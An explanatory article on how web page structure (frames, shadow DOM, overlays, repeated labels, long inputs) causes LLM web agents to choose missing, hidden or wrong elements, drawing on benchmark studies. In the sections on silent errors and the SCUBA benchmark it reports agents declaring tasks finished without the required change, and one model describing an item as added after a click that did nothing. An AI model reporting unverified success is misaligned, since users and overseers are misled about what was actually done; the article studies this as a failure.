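# How web page structure causes action errors in LLM agents

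## How does a web page reach a language model, and how can an action go wrong?

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate websites on a person's behalf. The person gives an instruction, such as "order printer paper with express delivery", and the agent clicks buttons, fills in fields and moves between pages until it judges the task complete. The model receives a description of the page and writes an action as text, which ordinary software then performs in the browser. An action error happens when the agent names an element that the page does not contain, one that cannot respond, or the wrong one of several look-alikes. Developers design pages for people to look at, and features that work well on a screen, such as pop-up dialogs and repeated buttons, can make a page hard to operate through text.

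### Observation, action, new observation

Web agents generally run in a loop, which *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the task instruction, the current observation and, in some set-ups, a history of earlier observations and actions. The browser performs the action, which changes the state of the page, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent issues a "finished" action or reaches the step limit, which Enomoto and colleagues set at 15.

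An observation is the text or image that represents the page to the agent at one step. It is made from the full page state in the browser, and the model cannot see anything lost in that conversion unless a later observation includes it.

Most text observations start from HTML, the format developers write pages in. HTML marks each element with a tag, such as `<button>`, and elements can contain other elements. The browser converts this text into the DOM (document object model), a tree of objects representing the page's elements, attributes and text. Scripts can change the DOM after the page loads, so the HTML an agent reads is usually the current DOM written back out as text. The browser also derives an accessibility tree from the DOM, for screen readers and similar tools. According to the *Accessibility tree* page of MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, each object in this tree can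 have a name ("Read more"), a role (link, button, list), a state (checked, expanded) and a longer description.

*WebArena* (2023), an early test environment for web agents, let agents observe a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, with the option to limit any of these to the part inside the browser window. Agents still differ mainly in which of these they read, which affects when an element becomes available to them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button further down the page. An agent that reads the DOM may have that button in its text from the start, along with material that the user cannot see.

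The agent then needs a way to name its target. BrowserGym, a widely used software environment for running and testing web agents, gives each element a unique identifier, called an element reference, and writes it into the DOM and the accessibility tree. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) illustrates this with the "Upvote" button of a forum post. An agent could write code that searches the page for the button, which takes some knowledge of the page's HTML, or it could click at screen coordinates 121, 197, or it could use the reference and write `click("169")`. Turning an intended step ("upvote the first post") into an action on a particular element is called grounding. With element references, the agent does this by copying the right identifier.

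### An example page

Suppose that an office-supplies shop shows its order form in a dialog, and that the dialog sits inside a frame. A frame, or iframe, embeds a separate document in the page, as MDN's *&lt;iframe&gt; HTML inline frame element* explains, and that document has a DOM of its own. The form has one "Apply" button for a discount code and another for the delivery speed. The shop enables "Place order" only after the customer has applied a delivery speed. Here is the HTML of this invented page, with element references (`bid`) on the elements that matter:

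```html
<!-- main document -->
<h1>Office supplies</h1>
<iframe bid="a" title="Order" src="/order"></iframe>

<!-- separate document that loads into the frame -->
<button bid="a1">Empty basket</button>
<div class="backdrop" style="position:fixed; inset:0">
  <div role="dialog" aria-label="Order form">
    <fieldset>
      <legend>Discount</legend>
      <div bid="a2" class="field">
        <label for="code">Discount code</label>
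        <input bid="a3" id="code" type="text">
      </div>
      <button bid="a4">Apply</button>
    </fieldset>
    <fieldset>
      <legend>Delivery</legend>
      <label for="speed">Delivery speed</label>
      <select bid="a5" id="speed">
        <option>Standard</option>
        <option>Express</option>
      </select>
      <input bid="a6" aria-label="Locker number" style="display:none">
      <button bid="a7">Apply</button>
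    </fieldset>
    <button bid="a8" disabled>Place order</button>
  </div>
</div>
```

The accessibility tree of the same page, slightly simplified and in the indented form that many agents read, is much shorter:

```
heading "Office supplies"
a  Iframe "Order"
   a1  button "Empty basket"
   dialog "Order form"
      group "Discount"
         a3  textbox "Discount code"
         a4  button "Apply"
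      group "Delivery"
         a5  combobox "Delivery speed" value="Standard"
             option "Standard" selected
             option "Express"
         a7  button "Apply"
      a8  button "Place order" disabled
```

To order with a discount and express delivery, an agent has to send five actions, one per step:

```
fill('a3', 'SPRING10')
click('a4')
select_option('a5', 'Express')
click('a7')
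click('a8')
```

These verbs are primitives from BrowserGym's *Action space*, and each takes an element reference as its first argument. The locker number field, `a6`, is missing from the tree because its `display:none` style hides it from users. The backdrop, which covers the whole frame behind the dialog, is also missing because it has no role or name.

Repeated labels are common on real sites. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan et al., 2026) reproduces an observation from a copy of a shopping site in which two products each have a button named "Add to cart". One button is beside a charging cable at $7.99 and the other is beside a speaker at $24.99, and the task is to buy the cheapest item. The two button lines are identical except for their references, so the agent has to use the surrounding lines to tell which one to click.

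### Four kinds of complexity

A page can be hard for an agent because it is large, deeply nested, layered on screen, or divided by internal boundaries. The example page is tiny but has the other three properties.

Size means the number of elements, or the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) needed to write them out. The listing above has 20 elements. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) counted an average of 2,473 nodes per page in Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. Tasks performed a median of six actions on a page, and 13 or fewer in 90% of cases. Since each action targets one element, a typical task uses at most about one in 400 of a page's nodes.

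Pages in business software are larger still. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT requests and similar office work. The ServiceNow pages contained between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens of HTML, even after the researchers removed scripts, styles and empty elements. For web pages in general, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues put the largest raw DOMs above 1,000,000 tokens and the largest accessibility trees above 100,000.

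That is why many agents read the tree or a pruned page, from which a program has already removed parts. On an easier set of WorkArena tasks, Enomoto and colleagues measured about 6,700 tokens per step for the tree and 56,700 for HTML, but the tree helped mainly the weaker models and made the stronger ones less accurate. Shortening a page can also remove the element the agent needs. One of BrowserGym's default methods cuts an observation from the bottom of the page upward, so on the order form the first control it removed would be "Place order".

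Nesting depth is the number of containers around an element. The discount field is inside four: a wrapper, a field group, the dialog and the backdrop. Real forms are nested much more deeply. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, found that a single text field labeled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines in the accessibility tree. The connections between the parts cause as much trouble as the length. The label, the text field and the message "This is a required question" were in different branches of the markup, and the field referred to the other two only through identifiers such as `i23` and `i25`. A model reading the HTML has to follow these identifiers to match each label to its field, whereas the browser has already done this when it builds the accessibility tree.

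The nesting carries some information an agent needs. On the order form, only the groups "Discount" and "Delivery" distinguish the two "Apply" buttons, so an agent given a flat list of controls could not tell them apart. But Kwon and Lee caution that nesting follows how developers wrote the markup, which may not match the functional regions a user would recognise.

An overlay is a dialog, menu or banner that the browser draws on top of other elements, and it may catch clicks meant for whatever is underneath. Neither tree records this layering well. In the tree above, "Empty basket" looks as available as any other button, although the backdrop covers it. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list overlapping elements among the things that the DOM and the accessibility tree do not fully convey, and BrowserGym supplies a screenshot partly for that reason. Layering can also scramble the order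 of the text. Vardanyan describes widely used form builders that place tooltips and help text at the very end of the document, to avoid problems with stacking order, and attach no reference back to the field they explain. The help text then appears beside the field on screen but comes last in the tree, after unrelated content.

Boundaries such as frames and shadow DOMs divide a page into parts that ordinary code cannot search all at once. In the example, a program that collects only the main document's elements would return the heading and the frame, but none of the form's controls. A shadow DOM is a subtree that a developer attaches to an element to keep that element's internals separate from the rest of the page. MDN's *Using shadow DOM* demonstrates this separation with a script that converts every text span it finds on a page to uppercase. The span inside the shadow DOM doesn't change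 because the search doesn't reach it. Browsers had long used shadow DOMs for a video's play and volume buttons. A script can still enter a shadow DOM marked "open" by explicitly requesting it, but if it is marked "closed", the usual request returns nothing.

Drouin and colleagues report that ServiceNow pages combine nested frames, shadow DOM and the company's own HTML tags. They built BrowserGym to read the contents of nested frames and shadow DOM, which they found other web environments of the time could not do. If an agent's software lacks this ability, elements inside those structures never enter the observation, so even a good model cannot choose them.

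### How an action fails

Before performing an action, the automation software checks its target. BrowserGym uses Playwright, a browser automation library. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting* documentation, a click request must match exactly one element. That element must be visible and enabled, must have kept the same position for two consecutive animation frames, and must be the one that would receive a click at that point. Playwright waits for these conditions and reports an error if they are not met in time.

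An action that the browser rejects because its target is missing, hidden, disabled, covered or of the wrong type is a grounding error. Enomoto and colleagues sorted such errors by the wording of the error messages, and six of their categories depend on the page. Each can occur on the order form:

| Grounding error | Action on the example page | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target not found | `click('a12')` | No element has this reference |
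| Target hidden | `fill('a6', '40')` | The style hides the locker field |
| Target disabled | `click('a8')` as the first step | "Place order" is not yet enabled |
| Wrong type | `fill('a2', 'SPRING10')` | `a2` is the wrapper around the text field |
| Option missing | `select_option('a5', 'Overnight')` | The menu has only "Standard" and "Express" |
| Click intercepted | `click('a1')` | The backdrop catches the click |

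Their full list also includes invalid web addresses and malformed commands, such as a scroll with an invalid argument. These errors have little to do with page structure.

A "not found" error often means that the model has invented an element that the page does not contain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tests for this strictly by giving the model a list of possible actions and counting any action outside the list as a hallucination. Without such a list, the diagnosis is less certain, because the agent may have correctly copied a reference from an observation that went out of date when the page replaced the element.

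*Finetuning LLMs for Automatic Form Interaction on Web-Browser in Selenium Testing Framework* (2025) documents similar hidden and wrong-type errors in software test scripts that language models wrote for Selenium, another browser automation tool. In one script, the model tried to type "a@a" into the container around an email field, and Selenium raised an exception. In another, it tried to enter a phone number into a field that was in the DOM but disabled or hidden, and the page did not react. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe an intercepted click in which an agent typed a query into Google and tried to click "Google Search", but the list of suggested searches had opened over the button.

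In that case the agent at least gets an explanation, because BrowserGym catches the exception and puts its message into the next observation. The agent can then close the menu or try something else, so a grounding error often wastes only one step.

The protection has gaps, though, because Playwright's checks vary with the action. It can fill in a text field that is covered, and it runs none of the checks before pressing a key on an element. On the order form, `click('a1')` fails, but `press('a1', 'Enter')` goes through and can empty the basket behind the open dialog, which a person using a mouse could not do. Playwright also treats an element as disabled only if it is a real button, menu or input with the `disabled` property. If a button that looks inactive is built from a plain container, Playwright reports a successful click even though nothing happens on the page.

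The hardest error to notice is a wrong-instance error, in which the browser accepts an action on an element similar to the intended one. At the fourth step of the order, the agent should apply the delivery speed with `click('a7')`. If it sends `click('a4')` instead, every check passes because the button exists, nothing covers it, and it works. The shop applies the discount code a second time, and the error field in the next observation stays empty. The agent then moves on to "Place order" and finds it disabled. This is a real grounding error, but the previous step caused it. On the shopping page of Yin and colleagues, the agent would get no such warning, because a speaker can be added to the cart just as a cable can.

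*SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of agent failures, lists the same kind of mistake for agents that click by coordinates. In one shopping task, an agent built on GPT-4V was supposed to open a product category by clicking its picture, but it clicked the nearby "favorite" icon and never recovered. The catalogue lists crowded layouts and similar elements close together among the usual causes. For an agent that reads text, the equivalent of crowding is a run of lines with the same role and name.

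When an error produces no message, agents tend to report success. Yin and colleagues tested six text-reading agents and found that in 75% of failed runs, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The researchers had deliberately altered the websites, in many runs by having the server send a false confirmation, so the figure does not measure how often this happens on ordinary sites. It does show that these agents rarely checked whether their changes had been made.

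### From one step to a whole task

Studies often report two measures, element accuracy and task success rate. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks the correct element. Researchers usually compute it from recorded tasks, such as those in Mind2Web, where an annotation marks the correct element for each action. Task success rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes correctly. If an agent gets four of the five order steps right but clicks the wrong "Apply", its element accuracy on that task is 80%, but it still fails the task.

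A step-by-step comparison can also mark an agent wrong when a check of the final order marks it right. For example, the agent may sensibly choose the delivery speed before entering the discount code, while the recording has the opposite order. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only the website's final data, so any route to the correct result passes. The result must be complete, so an agent that marks four emails as read fails if the task was to mark five.

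If an agent has probability *p* of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. For the five-step order at 80% per step, that is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the agent completes about one order in three. The chance falls to 26% for six actions, the median on a page in Mind2Web, and to about 5% for 13 actions. To finish five steps 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each one right about 98% of the time.

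The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, although BrowserGym's error messages may help it do so. If errors aren't independent, the same accuracy per step can produce very different task success rates. Suppose the agent understands the order form in eight runs out of ten and gets every step right, but misunderstands it in the other two and gets every step wrong. Its accuracy at each step and its task success rate are both 80%. If every run instead contains exactly one mistake, equally likely to fall at any of the five steps, accuracy at each step is still 80%, but the agent never completes an order.

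Measurements on long tasks support this, though they come from agents that call software interfaces directly instead of reading web pages. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single task segments. If it passed or failed each segment independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much comes from the agent recovering from errors.

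One error can also lead to others, as when the wrong "Apply" leaves "Place order" disabled. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a programming agent built on GPT-4 whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder files may explain some of that drop, since they would cause both the first failure and the later ones. But a comparison in the same work that held the model and task fixed found a similar pattern. After one departure from the expected sequence of calls, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

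## Why do agents name elements that are not on the page?

An agent that invents an element has a false belief about what the page contains. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), an agent is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". It tries to click a button with the identifier `submit-btn`, which does not exist. Reading the form correctly and then clicking "Cancel" would have been a planning error.

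There are two main explanations for invented elements. The model may follow a plan that works on most websites and name the control the plan needs, whether or not this page has it. Or the page, or the record of earlier steps, may be so long that the model loses track of what is on the page.

### Inventing the control that a plan needs

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* provides the most detailed evidence for the first explanation. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites with tasks from the Online-Mind2Web collection. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified text of the page and a list of available actions. The model had to write one short thought and then copy an action from the list. It could change only the explanation and any text to be typed, and an instruction in capital letters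 prohibited unlisted actions. In 300 runs of at most ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

In one run, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search field that was not among the available actions, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link in the header. Like this search field, most of the invented elements were common website controls, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", that would have suited the model's plan.

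The researchers looked for the same pattern inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (28 in this one), and normally only the last layer's output becomes a word. The logit lens converts the output of earlier layers into words too, which gives a rough view of how the model's prediction develops. Before an invented element, layers 21 to 27 settled on generic labels such as "Search" and "Enter". At layer 24 the top-ranked word was often the Chinese for "search", and the English word appeared in later layers. The model can hardly have copied the Chinese word from an English-language page, so it seems to have been drawing on a general idea of searching.

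The action list still influenced the model when it invented an element. The researchers took cases in which it had invented a "Search" element and added random noise to its internal representation of one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the task description left the probability of "Search" at 0.67, while noise in the action list cut it to about 0.33. The researchers could not identify what in the list made the model favour the invented element.

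Another test gives the plan explanation only weak support. After the model chose a valid action, the researchers deleted that action from the list and ran the step again. If models invent a control whenever the one they planned to use is missing, they should often do so here. They did in 38% of cases, not far above the 32.6% rate across all steps.

### Predicting and correcting the error

As a model reads, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that scores a token by taking a weighted sum of its activations. The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions to tell invented ones from valid ones, then tested them on 356 actions from other runs. One probe used the activations from layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random invented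 action above a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This does not prove that the model has already decided by then. The probe may be detecting signs of a difficult page, where the model would be likely to invent an element whatever it computed next.

To find out whether the signal helps cause the error, the researchers used it for steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. The probe's weights define a direction in which the "invented" score rises, and steering pushes the activations the opposite way:

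*h′ = h + αv*, where *v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *w* the probe's weights, *σ* the spread of each activation in the training data, and *α* the strength of the push. The best results came at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to write the selector, the text that identifies its target:

| Strength (*α*) | Invented actions that became valid | Valid actions that became invented |
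|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The model normally invents 326 of every 1,000 actions. Steering at strength 40 would leave about 48 of those and create about 47 new ones, lowering the share from 32.6% to roughly 9.5%. This estimate is rough because the published correction rates match fractions with a denominator of 41, which suggests that the researchers steered only about 41 invented actions. An action also counts as "corrected" if it appears on the list, even if it does nothing for the task.

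Steering at the end of the prompt worked much less well. At layer 18, where the probe had made its early prediction, steering corrected at most 41.5% of invented actions and broke 10.8% of valid ones. The early signal may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a target for steering.

The method also depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers rewrote the original JSON list as a numbered list with the same selectors, the probes became much less accurate, and the same steering corrected 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%. The direction the probe had learned partly reflected the list's format, so a developer who redesigned the prompt would probably have to retrain the probe.

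Changing particular parts of the model helped far less. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and draws on what the model learned in training. Earlier work on question answering had traced some invented answers to feed-forward networks outweighing attention heads, so the researchers tried many combinations of stronger heads and weaker networks. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the networks in layers 22 to 24, but it corrected only 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. When they also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27, 27.6% of valid actions broke.

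Disturbing one component at a time produced invalid actions, but they differed from the model's usual ones. The disturbed model wrote strings such as "VA R-1000000000", whereas the undisturbed model invented plausible labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The cause of these plausible inventions seems to be spread across much of the network.

These results come from one small model choosing from a flat list of actions. The prompt also included a summary of the page, but the researchers did not vary how deeply nested or how long the page was. The results therefore cannot show whether nesting makes a model more likely to name elements that are not on the page.

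### Larger models and other ways to name an element

The researchers note that even frontier models have invented page elements, and cite earlier work by three of the same researchers, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026). *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested gpt-5-nano, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5, which are small models in their families, but it does show how much the error depends on how an agent names its target. When gpt-5-nano had to write out the whole action, including the target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it only had to give the number of an action from a list.

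Much of that improvement may not be real, since Aghzal and colleagues found that the model tended to pick an arbitrary number when it was unsure. Instead of inventing an element, it chose a wrong one that the browser would accept. A wider set of actions, which included web searches and opening an address directly, also kept invalid actions low, at 3%. But 32% of the addresses that gpt-5-nano opened directly led to pages that did not exist, compared with 25% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 31% for gemini-flash-2.5.

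Model size matters too. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, counted failed runs in which an agent named an identifier missing from its observation. They compared the accessibility tree with a shorter numbered list of elements, and paired the list either with instructions written for the tree or with instructions written for the list. The ranges cover two websites:

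| Model | Tree | List, tree instructions | List, list instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5–8% | 3–5% | about 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10–13% | 13–22% | 2–3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37–65% | 26–34% | 19–31% |

The largest model made the error least often, and shorter text was not enough to prevent it. With mismatched instructions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with the list than with the tree on one of the two sites. The list's numbering may also hide some errors, because it runs from 1 to the number of elements, so a made-up number has a good chance of matching a real element. The tree uses the browser's identifiers, which can change from one observation to the next. When Wei and colleagues shuffled those identifiers on an otherwise unchanged page, the largest model chose a different element at 12.5% of steps and the small Qwen model at 20%.

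Agents that work from screenshots have the same problem. *HalluClear* (2026) sorts these agents' errors into eight types, one of which is acting on a nonexistent element.

### Long inputs and long histories

Gaur and Lane (2026) argue in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* that reading the raw DOM or accessibility tree at every step degrades a model's reasoning well before a long task ends. The usual explanation is that a model's attention weights are normalised over the whole input, so each token's share tends to shrink as the input grows (*Harness as an Asset*, 2026).

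As a simplified example, suppose that one token in an input of *n* tokens is relevant and scores *s* points above all the others, which score equally. Its share of the attention is *eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)*. With *s* = 10, the share is 77% in an input of 6,700 tokens, about the size of the accessibility trees that Enomoto and colleagues measured, but 28% in one of 56,700 tokens, the size of their HTML. With *s* = 12, the share falls only from 96% to 74% between the same two lengths. A larger score gap therefore lets a model keep most of its attention on the relevant element in much longer pages.

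This would fit Enomoto and colleagues' finding that "not found" errors rose when weaker models were given full HTML but barely changed for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is the strongest model for which any of these studies counted such errors, and newer models are now stronger.

Agents can complete far fewer tasks when their histories are long. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts, the second of which required remembering the first. Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They tested Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and o4-mini. The agents completed 40–50% of tasks without the added records, but fewer than 10% in the worst cases with them. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and that of o4-mini, a reasoning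 model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

When the agents failed, though, they mostly repeated an action that had no effect or wandered until they ran out of steps, and they did not appear to invent elements. Some carried on with the last unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a theme park map. The test also partly measured memory, because Chung and colleagues left each agent on an unrelated website, and it had to work out which site to return to. GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 72% of runs.

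Long tasks also contain more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of longer context, using nine mostly older models on artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. Shortening the context while keeping the number of steps the same made the results worse. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. But shortening the context also removed some of the agent's earlier working, so the experiment partly measures the effect of losing those notes.

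Removing old material helped search agents in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested four large open models on difficult web searches. The models often gave up, or gave an unsure wrong answer, long before their context was full. Among runs of similar length, this was generally more common when the record contained more failed attempts. Telling the models to keep searching made almost no difference. Handing searches to sub-agents that returned only summaries raised the average accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 54.4% to 64.9%, partly because it then searched for longer. These agents used search tools and did not choose among buttons, so the result is weak evidence about how agents name elements.

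The content of the history appears to matter at least as much as its length. When Enomoto and colleagues added the full accessibility trees from the previous nine steps of the same task, the average input grew almost sixfold, to about 39,000 tokens, but the success rate rose in all nine model settings tested, by 1.8 to 10.9 percentage points.

An agent can take an element's name from its history. In about half of the valid steps in the Qwen2.5 study, the model had used the same selector earlier in the run, and it could often recover the name from its history after the researchers scrambled the action list. If the page has since changed, an agent that relies on its history this way could name an element that no longer exists.

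## Where does the agent's view of a page differ from the user's?

An agent can read its observation correctly and still fail because the observation leaves out something the user can see on screen. The observation can also contain text that the page never displays. Some of these differences come from browser security rules, and others from how developers build controls.

### What drops out between the browser and the model

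Many agents collect a page's elements by running a script inside the page. Browsers prevent a script from one origin (the combination of protocol, domain and port in a page's address) from reading a document from another, so an advertisement in a frame cannot read the bank balance on the page around it. If the order form from the first section came from a payment company's domain, a script in the shop's page could find the frame and its position on screen but could not read the document inside.

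Automation software that controls the browser from outside can read a cross-origin frame by connecting to each document separately and joining the results, but its developers have to build that step. D2Snap, a method for shortening pages described in a later section, cannot read cross-origin frames.

A script can read the contents of an open shadow DOM, but it has to do this separately for each component, and components are often nested.

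A canvas is a single element on which a script paints pixels. Vardanyan points out that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva work mainly this way. The user sees cells, shapes and menus, but the DOM contains only the canvas, so the agent's software can't give references to the items drawn on it. A screenshot shows these items, but the agent then has to act on them by coordinates.

Other controls reach the model without a clear indication of their purpose. The browser normally names a button after the text inside it. If a button contains only an icon and the developer hasn't labeled it, the accessibility tree lists it with the role "button" and no name. Vardanyan found buttons like this in well-known form builders and content management systems, where they open date pickers and drop-down menus.

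Developers can turn a `<div>`, a general-purpose container, into a button by styling it and attaching a click handler, a script that runs when someone clicks. The handler usually exists only in the browser's memory, so it doesn't appear in the HTML text or the accessibility tree. The user sees a coloured rectangle labelled "Continue", and the model reads the word "Continue".

Help text at the end of the page's body, described earlier, does reach the model, but in the wrong place. Suppose the shop adds three things to the order form: an icon button that clears the discount code, a clickable `<div>` reading "Continue", and a help message about delivery. The tree might then include these lines:

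```
a3  textbox "Discount code"
a9  button
a5  combobox "Delivery speed"
    text "Continue"
    ...
    text "Express is available on weekdays only"
```

An agent with only this text cannot tell that `a9` clears the code or that "Continue" responds to clicks, and nothing links the last line to the delivery menu.

Vardanyan adds that agents see only occasional snapshots of a page. They can therefore miss animations, progress bars and notification sounds, and they may click where a moving target used to be.

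### A slider inside a component inside a frame

These barriers can occur together in one control. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe an agent that picks targets from a screenshot and then works out which element lies underneath. In one task, it had to set a salary of at least $100,000 in the retirement calculator of the bank Chase. The user sees a handle on a line, but the page builds it like this:

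```
main page
└── iframe, loaded from a different domain
    └── mds-slider (a web component)
        └── open shadow DOM
            └── <input type="range">, hidden
```

A script that enters the frame but not the shadow DOM finds only a tag called `mds-slider`, which is not a standard HTML control. SuperBrowser reached the slider in five steps:

1. A vision model drew a box around the handle on the screenshot and labelled it "Salary slider thumb".
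2. The agent asked the browser which element was at the centre of the box. The answer was the frame, since the main page treats everything inside a frame as one rectangle.
3. The agent entered the frame's document, converted the coordinates to the frame's own, and asked again. This time it found the `mds-slider` component.
4. A search that also enters shadow DOMs found the hidden input.
5. The agent dragged the handle and fired a change event on the component, which is the signal that tells a page's scripts about a new value. The calculator then displayed $110,000.

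Mostafa and Saha report that the new value never took effect without the search inside the shadow DOM. It is less clear how the agent got into the frame, because they call the frame cross-origin, but their log records that the agent could open its document directly, which browsers normally forbid across origins. When SuperBrowser cannot open a frame's document directly, it can switch to Puppeteer, an automation library that controls the browser from outside.

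Even a frame from the same origin can cause errors. On a children's maths site, the quiz fields were in such a frame. Clicking on the frame from outside did not place the cursor in the field, so the typed answer was lost. The agent had to set the value with a script inside the frame and then fire the events that typing would have caused, after which the "Submit" button became active. Quizzes and calculators in frames can also change without changing the main page's DOM, so SuperBrowser keeps a separate fingerprint of the frames' contents to detect when its earlier view is out of date.

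Agents that use screenshots can also miss elements. SuperBrowser's vision model normally lists at most 50 elements per screenshot, and it sometimes leaves out a small but essential icon or checkbox. On about 4% of pages, it found no target with enough confidence, so the agent fell back on listing DOM elements. Its success rate on those pages was about 15 percentage points lower.

### How much do missing elements matter?

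*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Salesforce, a platform companies use to manage customers and sales. Its 300 tasks are based on interviews with Salesforce users. Some of the agents used browser-use, an open-source framework that lists a page's interactive elements as text and draws a numbered box around each one on a screenshot.

The framework's standard parser extracts elements from the DOM, but it missed some types of element, which made many tasks infeasible. For example, it did not detect the "Add" button that moves an item from a list of available objects to a list of selected ones, so the button got no number and the agent could not click it. The researchers rewrote much of the parser to find more of Salesforce's interactive elements and to handle frames, including cross-origin ones. They say the agents would have done significantly worse without these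 changes, but they give no figure for the standard parser.

Human annotators also completed the tasks using the customised parser's numbered boxes, so the parser probably missed little that mattered. The best agent still failed about half of all tasks, and those failures must mostly have other causes. Dai and colleagues doubt that one parser can work for every website, so each platform may need its own.

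Other agents in the same benchmark received only a screenshot. This table compares the success rates of agents that use the same model. A demonstration here is a written plan based on how a person completed the same or a similar task.

| Model and setting | DOM text and marked screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with demonstrations | 46.2% | 47.7% |
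| GPT-5 | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 with demonstrations | 53.9% | 40.4% |

Agents with DOM text did better in three of the four comparisons, but the agents also differed in their available actions and in the software around the model. For instance, the screenshot version of GPT-5 ran in the Agent-S2.5 framework, where a separate small model chose the coordinates. With demonstrations, Claude did slightly better without the DOM, so the demonstrated plan made up for whatever the screenshot lacked.

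The "Add" button also shows how a screenshot agent can fail. The screenshot showed the button, a small arrow, but Claude clicked the word "Add" beside it, and nothing happened. The click went into its history as a completed action, and in the next step Claude described the item as added and moved on. Given the customised parser's list, the same model chose the right element by number. Agent-S2.5 also missed the button at first, but its step for checking the previous action found that the list of selected objects was still empty, and it tried again and succeeded.

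The clearest cases for reading a page's structure, and for using screenshots instead, come from WindTunnel, a test in which the company nekuda ran browser agents on eight sites. One task asked which services a studio offers. According to nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents that read the page's structure succeeded in all 12 attempts, and agents that used only screenshots failed in all 15. When the question was which service is free, the first group succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts and the second in one of 15. This is probably because the booking page lists its services in a drop-down menu, whose options are in the DOM even when the menu is closed. ComponentBench, which the next section covers, also compares the two kinds of input.

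The opposite happened when the task was to create a draft invoice. An agent that read only the accessibility tree failed all six times, but the screenshot agents succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, and an agent that combined the DOM with screenshots succeeded every time. Vardanyan also favours combining the tree with selective screenshots. His agent solved about 85% of the 53 challenges in a benchmark called WebGames, compared with about 50% for earlier agents. It differed from them in several other ways, so the combined view may not explain the whole gain.

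*Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, May 2026) describes a system that turns plain-English instructions into scripts that test websites. The study raised the system's success rate from 55% to 93% on 176 scenarios across an online shop, an office dashboard, a content management system and a banking portal. Shadow DOM and frames accounted for 23% of the remaining failures.

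The 23% is a share of the other 7%, or about three of the 176 scenarios. The paper's results section attributes these failures to shadow DOM alone, but its limitations section also includes frames. The researchers say that workarounds exist but that they had not implemented them.

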